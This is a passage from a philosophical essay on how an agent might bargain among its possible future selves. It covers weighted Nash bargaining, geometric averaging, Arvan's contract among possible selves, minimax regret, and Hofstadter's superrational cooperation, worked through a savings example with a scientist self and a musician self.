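Harsanyi and Selten derived these exponents by adding two axioms to Nash's. The first says that if the solution is the same under two sets of probabilities, it is the same under any mixture of them. The second says that splitting a type in two should not matter if both halves have the same options and utilities. Suppose we split the musician into one born on a weekday, with probability 0.28, and one born at a weekend, with probability 0.12. Both want money in the same music fund. Their factors in the product, (100 − *r*)^0.28 and (100 − *r*)^0.12, multiply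 to (100 − *r*)^0.4, so research still gets 60. If all three selves had equal exponents, research would get only a third of the money, and an agent could favour any self by splitting it into more selves.

Treutlein has a related objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which can give two parties with the same goal no more than it would give one. Yet the rule is very sensitive to differences in goals. If the musician will be either a violinist (0.25) or a singer (0.15), and each wants money for a separate fund, the rule gives each of the three funds a third. The scientist then drops from 50 units to 33 because of a distinction that has nothing to do with science. The weighted Nash rule gives the scientist 60, the violinist 25 and the singer 15. Treutlein also finds it very appealing that, under this rule, the violinist and singer would again end up with 25 and 15 if they renegotiated over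 the remaining 40 units with the scientist's 60 fixed.

Treutlein extends Harsanyi and Selten's rule to any number of players. In one of his examples, three quarters of the players are expected to be of one type and a quarter of another, and each can produce value for both types with diminishing returns. If they all pursue their own values, the common type gets a utility of 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. The weighted Nash rule raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39. Both types gain because players give up very little of their own value when they start helping the other type.

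Treutlein thinks the weights are also fair, since a more probable type can expect to occupy more universes. The savings agent will be one person in one world, so that reason does not apply to it. The argument about splitting types still applies, because it requires only that the terms not depend on how finely we describe the selves.

The gains from cooperation depend on what each type believes once it knows its own type. In another of Treutlein's examples, two types are equally likely at the start, but each thinks that any other player shares its type with probability *q*. Cooperation raises each type's expected utility by 41 per cent when *q* is 0.5, by 5 per cent when *q* is 0.75, and not at all when *q* is 1. The last case applies to a scientist who has already arrived and so knows that there is no musician.

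### Comparing the selves and choosing their weights

An agent that prefers to maximise expected utility has to put the scientist's and the musician's utilities on one scale. Pettigrew examines several ways to do this, including Harsanyi's proposal to imagine oneself in each person's place and ask, for instance, whether it is better to be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Pettigrew objects that the choices that trouble us most are often those where our later selves are hard to imagine. Someone without children may be unable to judge how bad it would be, as a parent, to see their child lose a job.

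Another method sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Pettigrew asks us to imagine Michael, who keeps thinking of worse ways for a life to go. Each new worst outcome is set at 0, which raises the value of everything between it and the best, so lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to Michael just because he has imagined something worse. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule scales utilities in a similar way, from the fallback to the best attainable outcome. Michael's imagined outcomes would not affect it, but changes in what he could actually get would.

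A third method relies on outcomes that a person values equally before and after a change. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job, might say that chocolate ice cream means as much to her as ever. But a full description of any outcome includes her job, and joining the police changes how much she values every job, so there may be no outcome that she values equally before and after. Pettigrew instead proposes comparing differences in value. Aneri might judge that an outcome's value to her has risen by the same amount as her old preference for chocolate over vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to fix the zero and the unit of her new scale.

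The scientist and the musician could not compare their values with each other's in this way, since neither has ever been the other. But each would remember being the present agent, so each could compare its values with that agent's. If the agent can predict these comparisons, it can link the two scales through its own. In the savings example it needs only a common unit, because adding a constant to the musician's utilities raises the value of every division by the same amount. Aneri's choice affects which self will exist, so she also needs a common zero.

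Even on a common scale, some selves may deserve more weight than others. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on these weights, and thinks the constraints that do exist have more to do with morality. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. They might share its memories, beliefs or values, or one self might have made sacrifices that benefit the other. In one version of Aneri's case, joining the police is worth 3 to her present self and 10 to her future self, while the conservation job is worth 5 to both. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, she should join the police when 3α + 10(1 − α) > 5, which means when α < 5/7.

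The savings agent may also have values today. Suppose it now gets 1 unit of utility from each unit put into music and 0.7 from each unit put into research. If today's self has weight α and the self who arrives has weight 1 − α, each unit moved from music to research changes the weighted total by 0.2(1 − α) − 0.3α, or 0.2 − 0.5α, so everything should go to music once α exceeds 0.4. An agent could also adjust the Nash exponents. If it felt twice as closely connected to the musician as to the scientist, the scientist's and musician's exponents would be in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, and research would get about 43 units. Arvan rejects probability weights altogether.

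Pettigrew defends his weighted average with the principle of minimal mutilation, his term for the idea that a compromise should distort the attitudes it combines as little as possible. The main alternative is a geometric average, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them.

### A geometric average over who one might be

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant 2022) begins with a person behind the veil of ignorance. If that person is a utilitarian, they average everyone's utilities, as Harsanyi does, and need the probability of being each person and the scale of each person's utilities. An egalitarian follows maximin, and needs the scales and a zero point for each person. Garrabrant thinks we have some idea of the probabilities and the zero points, but almost none of the scales. With a bad choice of scale, either rule can give everything to one person. If Cookie Monster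 gets an enormous number of units of utility from each cookie, the utilitarian gives him all the resources. If Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit, the egalitarian spends everything on him.

Garrabrant proves that, given the probabilities and the zero points, some choice of scales makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree, and that the Nash outcome is where they meet. In the savings example, divide the scientist's utilities by 60 and the musician's by 40. At the 60/40 division, each self then has a utility of 1. The utilitarian's average is

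0.6 × *r*/60 + 0.4 × (100 − *r*)/40 = 1

for every *r*, so no other division is better. The egalitarian strictly prefers 60/40, since any other division leaves one self with less than 1. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld commented that Garrabrant had not shown this outcome to be the only one with the property. Garrabrant agreed that an earlier claim about uniqueness might be wrong, and added a proof for the case in which everyone ends up with the same utility.

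The Nash product with probabilities as exponents is a weighted geometric average. An agent that follows the rule therefore averages over its possible future selves, as an expected-utility maximiser does, but by multiplying rather than adding. The 60/40 division has a geometric average of 51, an even split has one of 50, and any division that leaves a self with nothing has one of 0. The rule thus gives unlikely selves a share without letting them take everything. If a self with a probability of 0.001 valued each unit in its fund at 10,000, an expected-utility maximiser would give it everything, while the weighted Nash rule would give it a tenth of a unit.

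The main objection to geometric averaging is that it breaks the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery between A and a third outcome C to the same lottery with B in place of A. Suppose the savings agent must put all its money in one fund. Both choices have a geometric average of 0, so it is indifferent between them. But a lottery that picks research with probability 0.6 gives the scientist an expected 60 units and the musician an expected 40, for a geometric average of 51. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to either of its prizes. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* acknowledges that an expected-utility maximiser never does this.

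Applying the rule again after the lottery can get the agent into trouble. If the lottery picks research, that result has a geometric average of 0, while a new lottery has one of 51. The agent will want to keep drawing and might pay for each draw.

Defenders of geometric averaging reply that the independence axiom leaves no room for fairness. Suppose there is a half chance that the agent will lose control of its savings and all 100 units will go to research. If the agent plans to give research *r* units when it keeps control, the scientist's expected amount is 50 + *r*/2 and the musician's is (100 − *r*)/2. The weighted Nash rule now gives research only 20 units and music 80. The axiom forbids this change, even though the change compensates the musician for the risk of getting nothing. On the repeated lotteries, defenders say the agent should judge its whole policy in advance and keep to it,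 because both selves have already had their chance.

The axiom is also disputed. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends it with an argument about choices made one after another, but notes that the axiom conflicts with some preferences that seem rational. In Maurice Allais's well-known example, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble that will probably pay the same, might pay five million and has a small risk of paying nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The axiom rules out this combination of preferences.

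The reply about policies is weaker than the reply about fairness because it assumes that the agent will keep to a policy even when it would prefer something else at the time. Whether possible selves can do this is the question at issue.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, if utility is linear, the Nash rule gives a 60/40 split of the money the same score as a lottery for all of it at those odds. They point out that people drawn to splitting a charitable budget would not generally be just as happy to flip a coin for the whole sum. One explanation is that these people's utilities are not linear. With square-root utilities, expected utility already favours a split, so the agent does not need a bargaining rule to justify one.

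### Which decisions to bargain over together

The terms also depend on whether a self cares about worlds in which it does not exist. An example from the literature on geometric averaging concerns an agent who gives two thirds of the weight to a wish to save the world and one third to a wish to play video games. It might find itself in any of five worlds, and an hour of work in world *i* does *i* times as much good as an hour in world 1. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of its time that it would spend on saving the world in world *i*. The wish to save the world applies to all five worlds, so its utility is

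*S* = *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + 3*s*₃ + 4*s*₄ + 5*s*₅.

Suppose first that the wish to play is equally indifferent to where the playing happens. Its utility is *G* = 5 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅), and the Nash rule maximises *S*² × *G*. The best policy is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the others. But someone who wants to play a game usually wants to play it in the world they are in. If so, there are five players with a weight of 1/15 each, and the rule maximises

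*S*¹⁰ × (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)(1 − *s*₅).

At the maximum, 10*i*/*S* = 1/(1 − *s*ᵢ) for every world. The solution is *s*ᵢ = (*i* − 1)/*i*, which gives *S* = 10. The table compares these policies with a separate bargain in each world, which splits the time in proportion to the weights, two thirds and one third.

| World | Work, one player for all worlds | Work, a player in each world | Work, separate bargains |
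|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Total good done (*S*) | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Total playing time | 2 | 2.28 | 1.67 |

With a player in each world, a joint bargain does as much good as separate ones and leaves more time for games. But the players in worlds 4 and 5 do worse under the joint bargain, because they get a quarter and a fifth of the time, respectively, while separate bargains would have given each of them a third.

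Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same dependence when an agent faces several decisions in one world. Suppose the savings agent must also divide 100 hours between laboratory training and practising an instrument. The scientist values each unit of research money at 1 and each hour of training at 0.25. The musician values each hour of practice at 1 and each unit of music money at 0.25. If the agent divides the money and the hours separately, the weighted Nash rule splits each 60/40 in the scientist's favour. The total value is then 60 + 15 = 75 for the scientist and 40 + 10 = 50 for the musician.

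If the agent settles the decisions about money and time together, it can give each self what that self cares about most. All the money goes to research and all the time to practice, and both selves get 100. This is the weighted Nash outcome, since moving any money or time the other way would lower the product. Adding the decision about time has cut the music fund from 40 units to nothing.

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give her budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping the homeless. The budget matters most under the utilitarian theory, and the killing matters most under common-sense morality. If Jenny applies the Nash rule to the two choices separately, she should flip a fair coin for each, which has an expected value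 of 0 under both theories. If she applies it to them together, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both theories.

Joint bargaining is clearly better for all the parties here, but an agent can't bargain over everything at once, because nobody can list every decision of a lifetime. There is also no privileged way to break a life into smaller problems. The savings agent, for example, would have to decide whether its childhood piano lessons already count towards the musician's share. Maximising expected utility avoids this difficulty when the decisions are separable. In the example with the 100 hours, it gives all the money to research and all the time to practice, whether the agent takes the decisions together or separately.

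Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected-value maximisation to the Nash rule. They think the strongest argument for the Nash rule is that it gives less influence to improbable theories with enormous stakes. An agent that maximises expected value also has to compare the scientist's utilities with the musician's, which the Nash rule does not require.

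## Requiring the agreement of every possible self

Some bargaining rules leave a very unlikely self with almost nothing. The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks an agent should instead act on terms that all its possible selves could accept, however unlikely they are. In *Rightness as Fairness* (2016), he builds a theory of morality on this requirement. The theory is the fullest philosophical account of a bargain among possible selves, although he has since given up one of its main claims.

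### Wanting to know what one will want

People facing a big decision sometimes want to know beforehand whether they will regret it. Someone buying a house wants to know what the housing market will do. A student tempted to cheat on an exam wants to know whether they will get caught and, if not, whether they will feel guilty. In *Morality, the Problem of Possible Future Selves, and Christmas Parables*, Arvan recalls an argument with his spouse in which he wanted to say something cruel. He kept quiet because he imagined a future in which he could never take it back.

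Whether the student will regret cheating depends on what they will later care about, which they do not yet know. Arvan calls this the problem of possible future selves. It arises only when a person wants to know their future interests rather than guess at them.

The obvious response is to guess how one's future self will feel. A decent student will probably feel bad about cheating, and a gangster probably won't. Newey (2017), in a review of *Rightness as Fairness*, reports that Arvan would accept this approach if there were nothing better. But the student wanted to know that they would have no regrets, and a 90 per cent chance of having none doesn't satisfy that. We might reply that it is pointless to want such knowledge because nobody can have it. Arvan answers that being rational means taking the best means to satisfy the interests one actually has, and the student does have this interest.

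The philosopher Michael Smith suggests that rationality requires us to make our motivations consistent over time. If the student could always want the same things, today's wishes would be a reliable guide to tomorrow's. Arvan thinks this fails too, because we control only some of our interests. Some are voluntary, such as whether to dwell on the past. Others are semivoluntary, meaning we can change them within limits and with some difficulty. The rest are involuntary, like anger that comes over us whether we want it or not, and we cannot make these consistent just by deciding to.

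### The contract

Arvan concludes that the problem has only a partial solution. The student cannot find out which future will occur, but the student's later self will be able to choose some of its own interests. So the present and later selves can agree on interests to share. Jaquet's *Review of Rightness as Fairness, by Marcus Arvan* illustrates this with a choice of career. Suppose all your possible selves should agree to want to be a philosopher. If you act on that agreement now and your later self keeps to it, you already know one thing your later self will want.

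Every possible self has to be a party to the agreement, because an agreement with only the likely ones would be another bet. Arvan rules out betting on a majority of them for the same reason. He calls the resulting principle the Categorical-Instrumental Imperative. Under this principle, when you want to know your future interests before you act, you should act on the interests that your present self and every possible future self could rationally agree to share, and pursue them for their own sake. When the future comes, you should choose to stand by what you did.

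The last instruction is essential because the student can learn nothing from the agreement about a later self that ignores it. Arvan therefore has the agent assume that every self it might become will keep the agreement. Rawls makes a similar assumption, but about all the citizens of a society. Arvan's assumption leaves open whether a later self would have reason to keep the agreement.

The possible selves must also agree on when to deliberate this way. Suppose you hear that a friend is gravely ill in hospital, and you stop to consider whether your future self would want you to visit. Your future self may be ashamed that you had to think about it, or may never forgive you for arriving a few minutes too late. So your possible selves could agree that you should just go.

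### From one's own selves to everyone

So far the contract covers only one person's future. In *Derivation of Morality from Prudence*, Arvan (2020) extends it to other people by pointing out that we do not know whom we will come to care about. His example is a politician who passes a law against gay marriage and then learns that their own child is gay. Some of the politician's possible selves are selfish, some care about particular people, and some care about all sentient beings equally. Arvan argues that terms acceptable to all of these selves must take account of everyone they might care about. On his view, being fair to all one's possible selves therefore requires the same actions as being fair to all sentient beings.

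He models this requirement with a veil of ignorance, which he calls the Moral Original Position. Behind it, you assume that your interests could turn out to be those of any human or animal, and you may not use probabilities. You also have to represent animals, since they cannot make agreements themselves.

Arvan compares two worlds to show what someone in this position would want. In one, two people both set their hearts on the same house, so one of them is bound to be disappointed. In the other, one of them decides to let the other have it and looks for a different house. Leaving costs aside, the second world is better from behind the veil, because neither person's wishes now stand in the way of the other's. More generally, the chooser wants every self it might turn out to be to have a chance of getting what it wants. From this Arvan derives four principles of fairness:

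- *Negative fairness:* avoid and minimise the coercion of any sentient being.
- *Positive fairness:* help sentient beings to achieve what they cannot best achieve alone, if they want help.
- *Fair negotiation:* settle costs and conflicts through negotiation in which everyone affected has equal bargaining power, or imagine such a negotiation if a real one is impossible.
- *Virtues of fairness:* develop lasting traits of character that support the other principles.

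The argument for negative fairness is that anyone who wants something also has reason not to want anything to stop them from getting it. If you want an ice cream, it makes no difference to you whether a thief takes it or the sun melts it, so Arvan counts both as coercion. Similarly, the argument for positive fairness is that anyone who wants something also has reason to want help getting it, except with things they can do better by themselves.

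These two principles can conflict with each other and with people's own wishes. Suppose someone is drowning in a shallow pond and a passer-by does not want to help. The law could force the passer-by to help, but that is coercion, and leaving the person to drown is coercion by natural forces. Arvan thinks it would be best if the passer-by chose to help and got some reward, such as public recognition. If the passer-by still refuses, Arvan thinks forcing them to help is less coercive than letting the person drown. Fair negotiation is meant to settle similar conflicts where the answer is less clear.

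### The argument from infinity

In 2016 Arvan also defended the contract with a calculation. He argued that a person has infinitely many possible future selves. If the student cheats, infinitely many of those selves do well and infinitely many do badly. He added an infinite gain to an infinite loss, got zero, and concluded that no bet on the future is worth taking. But he argued that the contract has infinite value, because infinitely many possible selves can endorse it.

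Dees, in a review of *Rightness as Fairness*, shows that this calculation fails because an infinite gain plus an infinite loss has no definite value. For example, 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + … and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … are both infinite. Subtracting the second from the first term by term gives 0 + 2 + 6 + 12 + …, which is also infinite.

Dees adds that a person's possible lives are surely finite, and that even if they were not, their probabilities would add up to 1, so the expected value of a choice could not be greater than the value of the best possible life. This reply assumes that there is a best possible life. If there were a 1/2 chance of a life worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8 and so on, each possibility would add 1 to the expected value and the total would be infinite. But it is hard to believe that there is no limit to how good a human life can be.

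The claim that the contract has infinite value also depends on adding up values that should be averaged. Dees imagines an action with four equally likely results, worth 10, −7, −3 and 0, whose average is 0. Suppose acting morally adds 6 to each result. The expected value rises by 6, not 24, because only one of the four results will happen. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by having more possible selves who approve of its choice, since it will become only one of them.

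### Must an agent care about all its possible selves?

Without the calculation, the argument depends on how much people want to avoid every possible regret. Newey doubts that this wish is as common as Arvan thinks. People put off seeing a doctor about a symptom, and they stay off social media to avoid learning the score of a match they have recorded. She thinks that saying we wish we knew the future is usually just wishful thinking, and that we accept uncertainty as a fact of life.

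She also thinks it can be rational to ignore some possible selves, such as any who will want to jump under a train next Monday morning. Arvan has a partial answer. He says someone who wants to live but feels driven to take an overdose is acting against their own ends, and much the same may be true of a person who suddenly wants to jump. But this does not cover a possible self with a settled wish to die.

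Newey's other example is a gangster who makes a deal only with her likely selves. She will intimidate informers, bribe officials and do what she can to stay out of prison. If she is caught anyway, her later self can agree that she chose as well as she could and have no regrets. Living this way also makes her more likely to become someone who shrugs off what she did. She may have kinder possible selves, but Newey sees no reason for her to care about them if they are remote enough.

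This is a serious problem for Arvan because his contract relies on later selves being able to choose how they view past decisions. The scientist in the savings example may have lost 40 units to a music career that never happened, but can choose to stand by the decision to hedge. A musician with an empty fund could also choose to stand by the decision to put everything in research, since research was the better bet. If selves can choose not to regret one policy, they can choose not to regret many others, and the agent cannot use the wish to avoid regret to decide which one to adopt.

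Dees objects that Arvan assumes we must care about our future selves, which the philosopher Derek Parfit showed we should not take for granted. This objection matters less for the savings agent, who we have supposed cares about the scientist and the musician. But the agent still has to decide how much each should count, and Dees also objects that I don't have a self-interested reason to treat someone's interests as equal to mine just because I might come to care about them.

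Dees says, for example, that he will never become a black woman, so he has no prudential reason to act as if he might. Arvan could reply that Dees might still come to care deeply about one. But people are more likely to come to care about their own children than about a particular stranger, and to care about them more. Arvan can give everyone equal weight only by ignoring these differences, and Dees thinks this step assumes an ideal of fairness that Arvan's argument was supposed to establish.

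The step from possible selves to everyone faces a further difficulty. Arvan describes a range of possible selves that runs from selfish to altruistic, but a person can also become vindictive. If the agent may not use probabilities, a self that would want a stranger to suffer has as much say as one that would want the stranger to flourish, and no treatment of the stranger satisfies both. The agent therefore needs a reason to favour the kinder self beyond the possibility of becoming it.

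### Would the contract be a moral one?

Jaquet grants Arvan the contract and the veil for the sake of argument, but denies that anything moral follows from them. If it were in my interest to accept the four principles, that would give me a practical reason to accept them, but it would not be evidence that they are true. Moral judgements might all be false even if we were better off believing some of them. At best, Jaquet thinks, Arvan has shown that we have non-moral reasons to do what people usually consider morally good, which would be quite an achievement.

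Arvan cites evidence that people who care little about their own future, such as psychopaths, also tend to care little about morality. Jaquet replies that prudence and morality could still be distinct. Both depend on the consequences of our actions, so people who don't appreciate consequences will neglect both.

In his later book, Arvan answers that the Moral Original Position is a moral model because it requires impartial concern for all sentient beings, which many philosophers consider a defining feature of morality. He also argues that we should be willing to revise our concept of morality if a theory explains enough, just as physicists gave up absolute space and time. Even if Jaquet is right, an agent can still use the contract to plan for its possible selves. Jaquet objects to calling the result morality, but the savings agent needs only a reason to accept the terms.

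### The 2020 revision

Dees had said Arvan must show that moral action has a higher expected value in the long run than immoral action. Arvan now says he has no proof of this, and he no longer relies on the mathematics of infinity. He also gives up the claim that virtually everyone has the motives that make the contract rational.

Arvan's new argument, in *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality* (2020), starts with prudence. He borrows the philosopher Donald Bruckner's idea of placing a single agent behind a veil of ignorance about its own life. Like Bruckner, he assumes that the best rule in this position is minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A self's regret is the difference between the most it could have got and what it actually gets.

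Arvan then argues that prudent people learn from experience to treat immoral acts as never worth the risk. They see criminals go to prison, unfaithful spouses get divorced and dictators lose power, and they come to want to behave morally for its own sake. Someone with these attitudes wants to be sure they won't regret a moral choice, so they face the problem of possible future selves and have reason to accept the contract. Arvan adds that people resent having sacrificed too much, for example for friends who never help in return, so he thinks the terms have to be fair to one's selfish selves as well as one's altruistic ones.

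This makes the argument more modest and more believable, but it depends on facts that differ from person to person. Arvan accepts that some dictators never suffer for their crimes, and that some people routinely get away with jumping queues and not returning favours. Morality may not bind such people, who could include Newey's gangster. Arvan leaves the question of how many there are to future research.

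The revision also makes the argument depend on probabilities again. A person with a strong enough aversion to regret may refuse to bet on any possible self. But Arvan's reason for acquiring this aversion is that immoral people *typically* end up worse off, which is a claim about likely outcomes. If they typically ended up better off, the same reasoning would recommend a different character. So the aversion protects the improbable selves, but the agent has it because it usually works out well for the probable ones.

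### Unanimity in the savings example

Moving any unit from one fund to the other makes one of the savings agent's possible selves worse off. If either self can veto a change, the agent must keep its initial division. An agent who had planned to put everything in research could never give the musician anything, because the scientist would object, and one who had planned an even split would have to keep it.

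Suppose instead that the selves must all agree to any departure from their fallback. If both funds stay empty without an agreement, no division leaves either self worse off, so unanimity rules out none. If research would get 20 units without an agreement, unanimity rules out only the divisions that give research less. The agent still needs a bargaining rule to choose among the rest.

Unanimity is more useful when all the selves can gain. Before the outcome is known, both selves have reason to approve of paying the patron, and of settling the division of money and training time together. But almost any sensible rule would recommend cooperation in these cases.

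Arvan could say that this treats the selves' interests as too rigid. In his housing example, the conflict disappears because one person decides to want a different house. Suppose the musician could learn to get 0.6 units of utility from each unit of money put into research. If the agent put all its money there, the scientist would get 100 and the musician 60. Both would be better off than with an even split and unchanged interests, as long as the effort of learning lowered the musician's utility by less than 10.

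Such changes can create something for the selves to agree on, but they do not determine which self should adapt. The scientist might equally learn to enjoy music. An agent that always gives less money to the self that adapts more easily penalises that self for being flexible. If the musician's lack of interest in research is involuntary, the conflict remains.

Minimax regret, the rule behind Arvan's revised theory, does choose a division. With *r* units in research, the scientist's regret is 100 − *r* and the musician's is *r*. The larger regret is smallest when *r* is 50, which is also the maximin division. The two rules differ if the research fund can accept at most 60 units. The best possible outcome for the scientist is then 60 units, so the scientist's regret falls to 60 − *r*. Minimax regret therefore gives research 30 units, while maximin still gives it 50.

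No division gives both selves what they would have chosen for themselves. Even under an equal split, 50 units go to a career that each self never had. Arvan (2020) describes prudent people as wanting to make as many of their possible selves as they can, ideally all, happy with their decisions. In a straightforward conflict over money, both selves can be happy with the decision only if they accept the rule behind it, and they may disagree about the rule too.

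### Should a very unlikely self have a veto?

An agent can take rare disasters seriously without giving every possible self a veto, even though the case for a veto is strongest when an unlikely self could suffer a disaster. An expected-utility maximiser already gives a 0.001 probability of losing 10,000 units of utility as much weight as a certain loss of 10.

A veto matters most when an unlikely self has only ordinary stakes. Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of becoming a musician. Putting everything into research then has an expected utility of 99.9, compared with 50 for an even split. Minimax regret still requires the even split because, like maximin, it ignores probabilities.

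The problem gets worse as the agent thinks of more possible selves. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, minimax regret gives an equal share to every self with a separate fund. With 100 units to divide among 100 possible careers, each fund gets one unit, and whichever self the agent becomes will regret the 99 units given to the others. If the agent really had infinitely many possible selves who each wanted something different, none of them would get anything worth having, even though their infinite number was supposed to make the contract so valuable.

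An unrestricted veto would also block every option, including doing nothing, because for any possible self that wants the agent to act, we can imagine another that wants it not to. The agent therefore needs to decide which objections count. It could let a self object only if the decision would leave that self in an unacceptable position and some alternative would leave no other self in one. But if each self needs 30 units for an acceptable life, the agent can protect at most three selves with separate funds, and it still has to choose which three.

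Arvan requires the possible selves to agree on the principle of fair negotiation without using probabilities, but he allows people to consider probabilities when they apply it. He thinks every possible self could accept this, since they all live in an uncertain world where people cannot avoid choosing on the basis of probabilities. Considering probabilities also lets people give priority to friends and family, whom they are more likely to care about than strangers.

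On this version, an unlikely musician can veto the procedure but not the division. That makes the proposal much more workable, and the agent could now use the weighted Nash rule. But it is not clear that every self would agree to the procedure. The savings agent *can* avoid relying on probabilities by dividing the money equally, and an unlikely self would prefer that. If the agent may overrule this preference because the self is unlikely, it no longer requires every possible self to agree.

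A weaker requirement avoids this difficulty. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* defends the view that an agent must give some weight to its future selves, since its decisions affect them, but leaves open how much. The agent then cannot ignore the musician, but it can give far less weight to a musician it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming than to the scientist.

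## Can each self assume that the others reason as it does?

The agent can divide its savings today without anyone's help. But in the patron's scheme, the scientist has to rely on the symmetry assumption, because it cannot ask the musician whether it would have paid. The best-known defence of that assumption is an argument about the prisoner's dilemma.

### Hofstadter's argument for cooperating

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting anyone. Each person's choice would apply in a single-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

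Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that if reason alone settles the question, everyone who reasons well will settle it the same way, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. A player needs to compare only those two results, and the $57 each gets if all cooperate is better than the $19 each gets if all defect. Hofstadter calls people who cooperate for this reason superrational.

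One of the friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the letter. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. If *k* of the other players cooperate, a cooperator gets 3*k* dollars and a defector gets 5*k* + (19 − *k*) dollars, which is 19 + *k* more. So a player who treats the other answers as fixed should defect, whatever *k* is.

Hofstadter replies that his argument needs no strange form of causation. A child who gets 39 learns what the other child will get without causing it. However, Nagel could agree that all rational players choose alike and add that they all defect, since knowing that reason has one answer is not enough to know which answer it is. The two men disagree about whether a player may count an act's being good news about other people as a reason to do it.

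The replies also cast doubt on whether people reason alike. Of the first seven people whose replies Hofstadter reports, five chose to defect and two to cooperate, and one of the cooperators had tossed a coin. Only 11 of the 21 possible pairs among them made the same choice, though he had picked them for their intelligence. Hofstadter thinks nearly all of his friends missed the critical step, and he came to wish his letter had stressed how rational the players were.

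### How strong the correlation must be

A player need not be certain that the other will choose alike. Suppose the other player matches one's choice with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. Someone who cooperates then expects 3*r*, since they get 3 if the other matches them and 0 otherwise. Someone who defects expects 1 × *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better when

3*r* > 5 − 4*r*,

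which means when *r* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

A high chance that cooperating will match the other player's choice is not enough reason to cooperate if that choice is unrelated to one's own. Let *a* be the probability that the other cooperates if one cooperates, and *b* the probability that the other cooperates if one defects. Cooperating is better when 3*a* > 1 + 4*b*. A player who is 95 per cent sure that the other will cooperate in any case has *a* = *b* = 0.95. Cooperating would almost certainly match the other's choice, but it yields only 2.85 on average, while defecting yields 4.8.

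In the patron's scheme, a self that pays expects 50*a* − 20 and a self that refuses expects 50*b*. Paying is better when *a* − *b* is above 0.4, or equivalently when *r* is above 0.7. This assumes the patron never errs. If the patron judges the counterpart correctly with probability *q*, the chance that the patron's judgement agrees with one's own choice is *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), and paying is better only when this chance is above 0.7. When *r* and *q* are both 0.8, it is 0.68, so paying is worse, although 0.8 for either would be enough if the other were 1.

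Copies can sometimes cooperate even when their choices are much more weakly correlated. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game in which each of twenty players either gives $2 to each of the others or takes $5. Giving is better when 19 × 2 × (*a* − *b*) > 5, so a gap of about 0.13 between *a* and *b* is enough. The more copies there are, the more gifts each one can receive. Gifts from possible selves do not add up in this way, because only one of those selves will exist. If the patron judged a counterpart drawn at random from a thousand possible careers, the gap would still have to be more than 0.4.

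### Which decision theories accept the calculation

Expected utility weights each state of the world by its probability "supposing" an act, which can be read in two ways. On evidential decision theory, this is the probability one would give the state on learning that one had performed the act, and the calculation with *r* uses this reading. On causal decision theory, supposing an act changes the probabilities only of things the act could cause, so *a* and *b* are equal and defecting always has the higher expected utility.

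Philosophers usually argue about this with Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the million is already either in the closed box or not. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both and 20 per cent favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger than the case for it.

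Critics object that if we choose acts for the news they bring, we will sometimes choose badly. Suppose a gene makes people prone to throat abscesses and to chewing gum, and gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die of an abscess. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Everyone should chew gum, but chewing is a sign of having the gene, so someone who chose acts for their news would seem to have to abstain. Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene that influences the choice, whereas players in Hofstadter's game make the same choice because they work through the same reasoning. On some theories, including timeless decision theory, an agent considers only correlations that come from shared reasoning, so it chews gum and cooperates with its copies.

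That distinction matters for the scientist and the musician, who share a childhood and a temperament. If the scientist feels generous because it has always been easily persuaded to give, the musician would probably have felt generous too. But on such a theory, this correlation is like one caused by a shared gene, and it gives the scientist no reason to pay. A correlation counts only to the extent that it comes from their reasoning about the scheme.

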